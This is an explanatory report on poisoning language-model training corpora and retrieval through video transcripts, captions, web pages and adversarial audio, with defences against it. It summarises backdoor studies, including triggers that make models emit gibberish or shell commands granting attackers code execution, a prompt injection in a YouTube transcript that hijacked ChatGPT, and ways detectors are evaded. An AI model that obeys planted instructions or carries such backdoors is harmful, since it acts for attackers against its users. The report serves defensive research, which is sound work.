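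No comparable estimate exists for transcripts. The Common Pile's filters kept 88% of its YouTube transcripts, but that figure covers only the last stage and describes ordinary transcripts. The chances of planted text getting through the earlier stages, from channel selection to the recogniser's output, are unknown, and the estimate for web comments can't be used in their place. The advertising route also looked open until someone checked each stage, which is a good reason not to guess.

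### What remains after a model rewrites the text

Some corpus builders have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They planted four kinds of text, each in more than 250 documents that had already passed the filters.

Random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, and word-for-word repetitions of a question survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger meant to activate them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

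A rewriting model keeps the apparent meaning of a text, including fluent false claims, and drops what looks like noise. The test used one model and one instruction, so other rewriting systems could keep more or less. Rewriting rambling speech into tidy prose is still likely to leave many false claims in place but remove most backdoors that depend on odd strings.

### What 250 documents did

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random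 positions in the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in total.

The researchers tried to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and considered an increase of 50 enough to show that the output had visibly broken down. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

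The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

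These results transfer poorly to adversarial audio. In the gibberish experiments, each document contained at least 400 random tokens after the trigger. No study cited here shows that an attacker can make Whisper write more than five chosen words. An attacker who altered 250 videos to add one false sentence to each transcript would plant far less text than Souly and colleagues did, and of a different kind.

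### Why a count and a percentage give different pictures of risk

If N documents each contain L planted tokens, and the whole corpus has D tokens, the poisoned share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{N \times L}{D}$$

If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, the attacker has to plant more text whenever developers enlarge their corpora, and the largest models are the hardest to poison. If it needs a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus gives no protection. It may even make the attack easier, as Souly and colleagues argue, because it draws on more sources that an attacker could reach.

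The difference is large for a corpus like the Common Pile. Many experiments poison 0.1% of the training data. For Comma v0.1-1T, that would be a billion tokens, more than a fifth of the 4.7 billion that came from YouTube transcripts. At 0.001%, the attacker would need ten million tokens. If each altered video contributed one false sentence of 20 tokens, that would take half a million videos, about half the collection. But if the attacker needed only 250 documents, that would be one transcript in 4,000, and the average channel on the Common Pile's list supplied more than 250.

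The attack therefore looks close to impossible by one measure and fairly modest by the other. Which measure applies depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, and the results of experiments since 2025 don't all agree.

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was much higher. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a four-billion-parameter model secretly use a software tool. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

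Training settings also change how many planted examples an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, a success rate above 80% required between 20 and 90 examples, depending on how strongly each example adjusted the model. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one training setup, and a corpus builder can't treat it as a safety threshold.

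Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case that fits neither measure. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that included the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for prompts with other names or none, and the copy trained with them gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

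The effect was stronger even though the number of poisoned examples had stayed the same and their share had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on those alone gives the model no reason to link German to the name. In their explanation, the clean lists help the model tell the two apart because they contain the task without the name. The team saw the same effect in a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models.

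All the language-model experiments in that paper involved fine-tuning, and poisoning still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. A developer who trains a model on suspicious data alone and sees no effect hasn't shown that the data is harmless, because a pretraining corpus always contains a great deal of clean text, some of which could provide the contrast.

Percentage is the better measure for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ignored backdoors and measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε grew. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models:

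$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The loss of quality approximately followed this power law. C and a changed with model size and training length, so the damage from a given share of poisoned data depends on both. The experiments also used larger shares of poisoned data than most backdoor studies.

This is the relevant measure for text that Whisper invents by accident and for attacks that cause random errors. Invented passages are a small part of the transcripts, and transcripts are a small part of the Common Pile, so the invented text probably had little effect on the general quality of the Comma models.

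### False claims, before and after instruction tuning

Someone who alters a lecture's audio is more likely to want a language model to repeat a false claim than to produce gibberish. A false claim needs no trigger and could affect anyone who asks about the subject. It is also short and fluent, so it is easier to make a speech recogniser output it than a page of random tokens.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested such claims along with three backdoors. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on example answers (instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

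Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after both steps:

- A trigger made the models write gibberish for up to 100% of prompts.
- A second trigger made them repeat their instructions, which could reveal confidential text.
- Planted claims made them favour certain products and false facts. One seven-billion-parameter chatbot answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

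The fourth attack was meant to make the chatbots comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but ordinary safety training overwrote it. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, though they mostly produced incoherent text.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower shares only for the gibberish attack, which they chose because it was the strongest. It persisted clearly at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. They did not establish how little text a false claim needs. The researchers point out that the models had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset. Longer training might strengthen or weaken the effect.

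Graf and colleagues tested claims that made up a smaller share of the training data, and their results are less worrying. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned.

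| Model size | Chat format, before instruction tuning | Chat format, after | No speaker labels, before | No speaker labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect was about the same at every model size. Afterwards, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The effect of text without speaker labels, the tested format closest to a lecture transcript, had disappeared in the two largest models.

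Lower shares still affected the models before instruction tuning. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens shifted the largest model's preference by 11.2 points. That share was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained. But the planted texts were only a few sentences long, so if each had roughly 50 tokens, the model would have trained on about 10,000 of them, all based on 40 originals. After instruction tuning, the shift was only 2.3 points. Graf and colleagues used 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three points may be due to chance.

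It is unclear why Zhang and colleagues found lasting effects while Graf and colleagues found mostly temporary ones. The two teams used different model sizes, claims and instruction data. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relationship between model size and the persistence of false claims, so size alone is a weak explanation. Neither team tested a model close to the size of a leading one.

Both teams also compared probabilities in their main tests of false claims. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to a false statement after training and still answer correctly when asked. A shift of a few points in such a test is therefore much weaker evidence of harm than the chatbot's wrong answer about Texas.

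Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that false claims may be a greater risk in languages with little text online, where an attacker could supply a larger share of the training data. This would matter for transcripts because speech recognisers are often less accurate in those languages, so corpus builders would have more trouble telling a planted sentence from an ordinary transcription error.

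### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

A gibberish backdoor is about the easiest kind to plant because almost any nonsense counts as success. A harmful backdoor has to produce coherent, specific text, and it has to remain after the developer trains the model to be helpful and safe.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which took part in the study, also said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that getting a model to output gibberish makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way to steal data.

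*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) supports that objection, but also shows that harmful backdoors are possible with more planted text. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that issue commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would let an attacker run software on the user's machine. Only the pretraining text was poisoned.

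With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. On a single attempt, the largest model did so about half the time. Vulnerability therefore increased with model size, whereas the claims planted by Graf and colleagues faded most in the larger models. The two studies planted different things, so a result for one kind of behaviour may not apply to the other.

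The trigger and the design of the poison made a large difference, so a figure such as "0.1% of the data" doesn't fully describe an attack. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues kept the more effective trigger but wrote the poisoned documents differently, the rate was 3.2%.

Just 250 poisoned documents reliably produced gibberish, but the backdoor for this harmful behaviour failed completely in all five runs that used that number, across all three model sizes. Each configuration was run only once, so a rare success is possible.

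Larger numbers of poisoned documents gave erratic results. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The middle model received fewer poisoned documents per parameter than the smallest and a larger share of poison than the largest, and neither measure alone predicts this pattern. Chance could explain much of the pattern, because three repetitions of the same experiment on the largest model, with 0.1% poison, gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

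The main obstacle for adversarial audio is the amount of text needed. The successful attack used 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens, which would be hard to supply through altered recordings. The recogniser would also have to transcribe the harmful command correctly, since even a small error could break the command.

Evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The test favoured removal because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer unaware of a backdoor would not usually know which examples to choose.

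In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferred answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But Lai, Carlini and colleagues found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) that clean reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, could greatly strengthen an almost inactive backdoor, though not when the original share of poison was lower. Developers therefore can't assume that post-training will remove the effects of poisoned data in the corpus.

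The planted text need not contain the trigger or the response it is meant to teach. *Winter Soldier* (2025), by Bouaziz and colleagues, describes this kind of indirect poisoning. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the method uses calculations on a model to construct training text that teaches a response to a secret prompt that never appears in the corpus. An investigator who searched transcripts for the prompt would therefore find nothing. The method is a poor fit for adversarial audio, however, because if the effect depends on the exact choice of tokens, each transcription error could weaken it.

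### When training audio poisons the speech model

An attacker who poisons the recogniser itself could affect its transcripts of many other people's recordings.

VenoMave, an attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, alters some of the recordings used to train a spoken-digit recogniser so that the trained model mistranscribes a particular recording in a way the attacker chose. *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (Fortier and colleagues, 2025) extends backdoors like the one for Whisper in *Hidden in Plain Sound* to models that combine a speech encoder with a language model.

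A poisoned recogniser could in principle put an attacker's chosen text into a pretraining corpus, if a corpus builder used it to transcribe recordings that contained the trigger. None of these studies tracked the text into a corpus. The attacker would also need to add poisoned examples to the recogniser's training data. That could be easier than it sounds, because OpenAI trained Whisper on audio and transcripts from the internet, and anyone can publish both by uploading a video with captions.

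## Case reports: text planted in captions and other public material

Outside laboratories, people have planted text in video captions, web pages and online discussions to influence AI systems, and some musicians have altered the sound of their recordings. No one traced the planted material in these cases into a language model's training data. Most of these attempts used methods easier than adversarial audio.

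### F4mi's captions

In January 2025, the YouTuber F4mi explained how she had sabotaged the captions of her videos to target people who download captions, have a language model rewrite them, and publish the result as a new video. She used a caption format that can hold text without displaying it, and hid junk text between the real lines. The junk came from public-domain works, according to PC Gamer's *One YouTuber has been poisoning AI tools that access her videos*. Viewers saw ordinary captions, but software that read the caption file got both the real lines and the junk.

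Hackaday reports that the trick worked in F4mi's own tests, and PC Gamer says that ChatGPT was among the models that made things up about the video. Neither report gives the number of tools or videos she tested.

Software that transcribed the audio still got the real content, because F4mi had not changed the sound. The oversized caption file also crashed some viewers' phones. She eventually left the junk only in the UK captions and provided a clean set for Australia, which summary tools then used, so they worked again. Some Hackaday readers worried that software that reads captions aloud or converts them to braille would also pick up the junk.

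The AI tools in this case read the captions while producing a summary or a script, which doesn't change the underlying language model, although PC Gamer describes the captions as data that AI is trained on. F4mi's task was also easier than a poisoner's, since any nonsense could spoil a summary.

Her hidden text could get into a corpus built from existing captions, but not into one built by transcribing the audio with Whisper. Corpora of the second kind are the most exposed to adversarial audio.

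One Hackaday reader suggested altering the soundtrack before upload so that automatic transcription fails. The reader called this easy but gave no example of anyone doing it. Laboratory results partly support the claim that causing transcription errors is easy, but not that it is easy to make a recogniser write chosen text after upload.

### Instructions in a video transcript

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions in a video's transcript could take over a conversation with ChatGPT. Only days earlier, OpenAI had started releasing plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services (Losey, *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4*, 2023). One plugin, VoxScript, could fetch YouTube transcripts. Rehberger added instructions to the end of the transcript of one of his own videos and asked ChatGPT to summarise the video. ChatGPT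 replied that the injection had succeeded and began telling jokes as a genie. Rehberger's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, on his blog Embrace the Red, adds that Google's Bard failed the same test because it could not load the transcript and made up the video's content.

According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Rehberger edited the text of the transcript, so the demonstration did not depend on a speech recogniser making a mistake. Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that it was the first example he had seen "in the wild" of such an attack on a ChatGPT plugin. It was in the wild only in that ChatGPT and the plugin were live products, since the video and the conversation were both Rehberger's and there was no victim.

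The result is weak evidence about the effect on training. An assistant can obey an instruction in a transcript because it reads the transcript while carrying out a task. During pretraining, a model only learns to predict the instruction's words, as it does with any other text. A transcript that hijacks every assistant asked to summarise it could therefore have no noticeable effect on a model trained on it.

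People can also choose their spoken words to influence an AI system. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect some people in meetings to repeat their points and use phrases like "key takeaway" so that AI notetakers include their views in the summary. They cite research showing that summarisers give extra weight to such phrases, but give no example of someone doing this in a meeting. The tactic would need no altered audio, and everyone in the room would hear the words.

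### Musicians who alter their recordings

Companies train music generators on recordings, which gives musicians a reason to alter the sound itself. Several projects offer musicians some form of protective noise, but public accounts of these projects contain more claims than test results.

HarmonyCloak, from the University of Tennessee, is a research method for making music "unlearnable". It adds noise to a song that brings a model's error on it close to zero. Because a model learns from its errors, it then learns very little from the song. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes the noise as imperceptible.

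The musician Benn Jordan presented a method called Poisonify in a video that yewknee's *Poison-pilling Music Files* (2025) dates to April 2025. The video shows software misinterpreting several altered pieces of music. It also shows an Alexa speaker failing to pick up Jordan's voice while a device of his is running. This demonstration is the closest any of these projects comes to attacking speech recognition, but it only blocks words and does not insert any. CDM, a music technology site, considers Poisonify a proof of concept that isn't ready for general use, because it needs high-end graphics processors and a huge amount of electricity and time.

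The start-up Poison Pill makes the largest claims. Its founder, Ben Bowler, told an interviewer that the noise it adds to music makes AI models confuse genres, and that he wants it to protect 20% of independent music. He argues that AI companies would then have to check and clean every track, and that paying for licences would be cheaper. MusicRadar's *With this poisoned music out there, we can bring AI firms* reports no test of the product and predicts that AI companies will find ways around it.

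None of these accounts identifies a commercial music generator that got worse after training on protected songs.

Downloads of Nightshade, a tool for images, offer some evidence of how many people might use such tools. Nightshade alters pictures so that image generators learn the wrong associations, such as confusing dogs with cats. Its developer, Zhao, told Scientific American that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded it. Downloads don't show how many altered pictures ended up in training data or what effect they had, but they do suggest that many people will try a protective tool if it is easy to use.

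The music projects target models that learn from sound, and their effect on transcripts is unknown. Disturbances designed for one speech recogniser often fail on another, so noise designed for a music generator is unlikely to make Whisper write any particular sentence. The noise could still complicate an investigation. CDM speculates that music distributors might license this kind of protection for their artists, in which case many recordings would contain deliberate disturbances unrelated to planting text.

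### A false web page and a 13-word comment

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote the hot-dog page that Schneier quoted. Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries above Google's search results and ChatGPT all repeated the page's claim in early 2026, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers warned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a statement that the page was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

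Schneier's post is titled *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the speed suggests web search (retrieval) rather than training. The change after Germain's edit also suggests this, because developers do not retrain their models every time someone edits a web page.

This explanation also fits a rival's failure. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that ranked her first, but the chatbot still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his page had an advantage in search because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated the claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. He had also picked a subject with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in it.

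Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured the effect of planted text on retrieval more systematically, using AI agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. For 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, they identified public discussion pages that kept appearing in the agents' searches. They then intercepted the search results, leaving the live web unchanged, and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin.

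| Agent | Search returned the altered text | Report named the fake item, when search returned the text | Report named the fake item, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's abstract gives a success rate of 38–51%, counting only the runs where search returned the altered text. Over all runs, the rate was 22–37%.

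When search did not return the altered text containing the 13 words, the fake item did not appear in any report. The agents used GPT-4o mini throughout, so this is clear evidence that the effect came from retrieval.

How often reports included the fake names depended heavily on the topic. When search returned the altered text, at least two-thirds of Co-STORM's and STORM's reports on alternatives to a roadside assistance company mentioned the fake company, but at most 30% of any agent's reports on investing in cryptocurrency mentioned the fake currency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of Co-STORM's reports mentioned a nonexistent compound.

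The team could not run the attack on commercial agents without posting false text online, so they counted the agents' citations instead. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

People already attempt this kind of manipulation, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A moderator of a Reddit forum about biohacking described a thread that seemed to come from someone seeking medical advice. After the thread attracted comments, the poster added a link to an app. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the thread. Reddit told 404 Media that it has long experience detecting such manipulation. The article doesn't establish whether the thread changed any chatbot's answer.

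### Why retrieval needs so little text

An agent reads little text for each question. The 13 added words were directly relevant to the question and made up between 0.1% and 3.1% of what the three agents typically retrieved when the attack reached them. In a pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens, the same words would be roughly one part in 60 billion. Retrieved text also stops having an effect when a moderator deletes it or it drops out of the search results, whereas an effect of training can last as long as the model is in use. A high success rate in retrieval therefore doesn't show how much text an attacker would need to plant in a corpus.

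The same comment could affect both, because some web comments also end up in training data. But neither Germain's page nor the 13-word study tested whether a model learned anything lasting.

Retrieval might also be an easier target for adversarial audio. If an agent read the automatic captions of an altered video, one false sentence could be enough, rather than hundreds of poisoned documents. Nearly a third of the user-generated pages that Gemini Deep Research cited were on YouTube. But the open agents used only text such as titles, descriptions and comments, and Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did not test attacks through audio or video. Even 13 words would be more than twice the length of the target text in Olivier and Raj's attack on Whisper. With about eight words, the agents named the fake item in only 15–43% of the runs where search returned the text.

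### No reported case, and few people looking

As of December 2026, no known report documents adversarial audio in a language model's pretraining corpus. The CommanderSong researchers put altered audio on YouTube but did not track whether it entered any dataset. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* describes a university study, not a real incident.

The lack of reports would mean more if people had searched thoroughly. Suppose that d is the chance that someone would have found and reported a case if any existed. If false reports never occur, then

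$$\frac{P(\text{no report} \mid \text{cases exist})}{P(\text{no report} \mid \text{no cases exist})} = 1 - d$$

Finding no reported cases should lower an initial 10% estimate that cases exist to about 1% if existing cases had a 90% chance of being found, but only to 9.5% if they had a 5% chance. Nobody has measured that chance for adversarial audio, but it is probably low. People who listen to an altered recording may notice nothing, a false sentence in its transcript can look like one of Whisper's ordinary hallucinations, and the largest AI companies do not publish their transcripts.

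Researchers have searched much harder for planted text on web pages and have found it. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 11,700 pages. That is about one page per 100,000 addresses, so a small search could easily have found none. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

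Google searched Common Crawl for planted instructions, but did not search audio. Most of the first matches were false alarms, often articles and research papers about this kind of attack. SecurityWeek reported that the rest were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search optimisation and some malicious attacks. Planted instructions are therefore present in the raw material for pretraining, though filters may remove many of them.

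The people in these cases planted text rather than altering audio, which is some evidence that adversarial audio is rare. F4mi edited a caption file, Germain wrote a web page, and the people promoting products on Reddit post comments. These methods take little effort, and the person using them can often check within a day whether they worked. Someone who altered a recording to influence pretraining might wait months for a new model, and even then would have trouble telling whether the recording had made any difference.

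## Tests of detection and defence

A corpus builder could look for signs of tampering in a recording, make the recogniser harder to fool, check the transcript, or filter the finished corpus. Researchers have tested some of these defences on adversarial audio. Others seem likely to help, but their developers tested them only on ordinary errors or on other kinds of data.

| Stage | Defence | What researchers tested it on |
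|---|---|---|
| Audio | Detectors that look for unstable or uncertain transcripts | Adversarial audio, mostly with chosen text, on recognisers other than Whisper |
| Audio | Comparison of several recognisers | Adversarial audio with chosen text, on DeepSpeech |
| Recogniser | Random noise or special fine-tuning | Untargeted adversarial audio, on Whisper and other recognisers |
| Transcript | Filters for machine transcripts | Ordinary recordings |
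| Corpus | Selected sources and provenance records | No attack |
| Corpus | Poison filters | Poisoned pairs of images and text |

None of the studies cited here tested a defence for Whisper against chosen text, which is the case that matters most for a corpus.

### Detectors that transcribe a recording twice

An attacker's perturbation makes one particular wrong transcript likely, but slight changes to the audio often weaken this effect. The correct transcript of clear speech is usually more stable. Several detectors therefore transcribe a recording in two ways and flag it if the results differ too much.

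Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, presented a detector that transcribes the beginning of a clip on its own, then the full clip, and checks whether the first transcript matches the start of the second. They tested it on DeepSpeech with clips of about four seconds, which they had altered using Carlini and Wagner's method. Given one altered clip and one ordinary clip, the detector gave the altered one the more suspicious score about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also caught all the CommanderSong clips they tried.

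Yang and colleagues then designed attacks that took the detector into account, and none got past it. However, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) report in *DistriBlock* that another team had evaded the detector by 2020.

Whisper would probably set off this kind of detector often without any attack. Barański and colleagues found that it usually invented different text when they changed the length of a sound. A warning about such text would be a false alarm for hospital staff looking for attackers, but a corpus builder has good reason to remove invented text whatever caused it. The check would take a lot of compute. Whisper pads every short clip to 30 seconds, as Zolkepli notes, so transcribing part of each window again could take nearly as much compute as transcribing all of it.

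The detector in *WaveGuard* (2021) transcribes a recording and a processed copy of it, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. According to Hossen and Hei, the processing includes filtering and lowering the sampling rate, and the detector had high success rates against four then-recent attacks.

Attackers who know how a defence works can often weaken it, and *WaveGuard* tests this. When the defence used simple audio processing, an informed attacker could escape detection with disturbances too quiet to hear. When it rebuilt the sound from a compact description based on human hearing, the attacker had to make the disturbance audible to escape detection. This helps if a channel has viewers who would complain about a strange noise, but it does little for an obscure video that nobody plays.

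A builder could also skip the comparison and transcribe only the processed copy, but the processing can then add errors to the transcript of any recording. When Yang and colleagues halved the sampling rate and restored it, DeepSpeech made 60% fewer errors on altered audiobook clips but almost four times as many on ordinary ones. Both effects were much smaller on Common Voice clips. Compression has a similar drawback. Wong and Shen suggest a low-pass filter, which removes high-pitched sound, as a potential defence for Whisper, but they were trying to stop sounds that prevent it from transcribing speech, rather than sounds that make it write particular words.

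### Detectors that measure uncertainty

Pizarro and colleagues transcribe the recording only once and examine how sure the recogniser was. At each step, a recogniser gives every possible token a probability. If p(i) is the probability of token i, a standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p(i) \log p(i)$$

Pizarro and colleagues expected adversarial audio to leave a recogniser less certain, because the disturbance and the speech favour different words. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and is about 0.06 when the recogniser gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, but about 0.69 when it gives two tokens 50% each. They calculated entropy and five other measures at each step, including how much the probabilities changed from one step to the next, and combined the values into scores for the whole clip.

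The simplest version of the detector learns the normal range of one score from ordinary recordings and flags anything too far outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks. Pizarro and colleagues tested it on seven recognisers covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin, using clips of up to five seconds. It ranked altered clips as more suspicious than clean ones 99% of the time, and more suspicious than clips with background noise 97% of the time. The figures for Yang and colleagues' detector on the same clips were 95% and 93%.

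Detectors would be less useful on a real corpus than these scores suggest, because nearly all the recordings would contain no attack. The Common Pile's 470,000 hours of video contain about 56 million half-minute windows. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 560,000 of them. If an attacker had altered 250 windows and the detector caught every one, only about one flagged window in 2,300 would contain an attack.

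There are too many flagged windows for anyone to listen to, but a builder could delete them all. This would remove about 1% of the text, which is a small loss for pretraining unless the false alarms are concentrated in particular accents or languages. Detection also takes little computing time. The detector added about 20 milliseconds per clip on a data-centre graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion to the length of the audio, one such processor could check the whole collection in about 78 days, and a hundred could do it in less than a day.

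The detector did much worse against attacks designed to evade it. Its versions classified between 45% and 61% of clips correctly on average, when guessing would get half of them right. These attacks needed far louder disturbances. On Carlini and Wagner's measure, which compares peaks, the original disturbances were on average 31 to 54 decibels quieter than the recordings, depending on the recogniser. The new ones were on average at most 18 decibels quieter.

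Pizarro and colleagues used that loudness to detect attacks. They removed high frequencies and background noise from each clip, transcribed it again, and compared the two transcripts. Depending on the version of the detector, this second check classified 88–97% of clips correctly when the benign ones were clean, and 86–95% when they were noisy. But the attacks in this test were designed to evade the first check, so the result doesn't show what would happen with an attacker who expected both.

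Pizarro and colleagues did not test their detector on Whisper. The detector should run on it, since Whisper produces the probabilities it needs, but the accuracy could be quite different. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper often gives invented words a high probability, even without an attacker. A builder who downloads YouTube's automatic captions could not use this detector because the captions come without probabilities.

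### Comparing several recognisers

An audio disturbance that makes one speech recogniser write a chosen sentence usually fails on others. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this weakness to detect attacks. They ran the version of DeepSpeech that the attack targeted alongside a slightly newer version and the commercial services of Google and Amazon. In one clip, a person says "I wish you wouldn't". The targeted version wrote "A sight for sore eyes", the newer one wrote "I wish you live", and both commercial services got the sentence right.

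Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on 2,400 ordinary audiobook clips and 2,400 altered ones. Their software compared how the transcripts would sound if spoken, so different spellings of similar sounds counted as near agreement. It classified 99.88% of clips correctly with all three of the other recognisers, and 99.56% with just one of them, the newer DeepSpeech.

The second recogniser has to transcribe ordinary speech accurately. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi, which was less accurate, fewer than 80% of the classifications were correct. The method will therefore probably work best for clear English and worst for languages in which only one recogniser is accurate.

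Suppose a lecturer says, "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries about forty trains a day."

- Recogniser A writes: "The bridge opened in 1932 and inspectors have declared it unsafe."
- Recogniser B writes: "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries about 40 trains today."

B makes a small mistake at the end and writes a number in digits, which is a harmless difference of format. A and B agree on the first six words and differ on the last five. Whether a detector flags the difference depends on how much text it compares at once. The table assumes that the recognisers agree on everything else and that the lecturer speaks 150 words a minute.

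| Text compared | Words | Words that differ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A 30-second window | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |
| The 25-minute lecture | 3,750 | 5 | 0.13% |

Two good recognisers could easily disagree on 5% or 10% of the words in a noisy lecture, so the false claim would not stand out in the average. Zeng and colleagues did not face this problem because the attacker had replaced the whole transcript of a short clip. For a lecture, looking for several differing words in a row would make more sense, since ordinary mistakes are often a single word or a formatting difference. This check would still miss a false claim that depends on one word, such as "unsafe" for "safe".

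The comparison also doesn't show which recogniser is right. A builder could run a third recogniser, have someone listen, or delete the passage. Deleting it is cheapest and loses little text, but the second transcription could double the computing bill.

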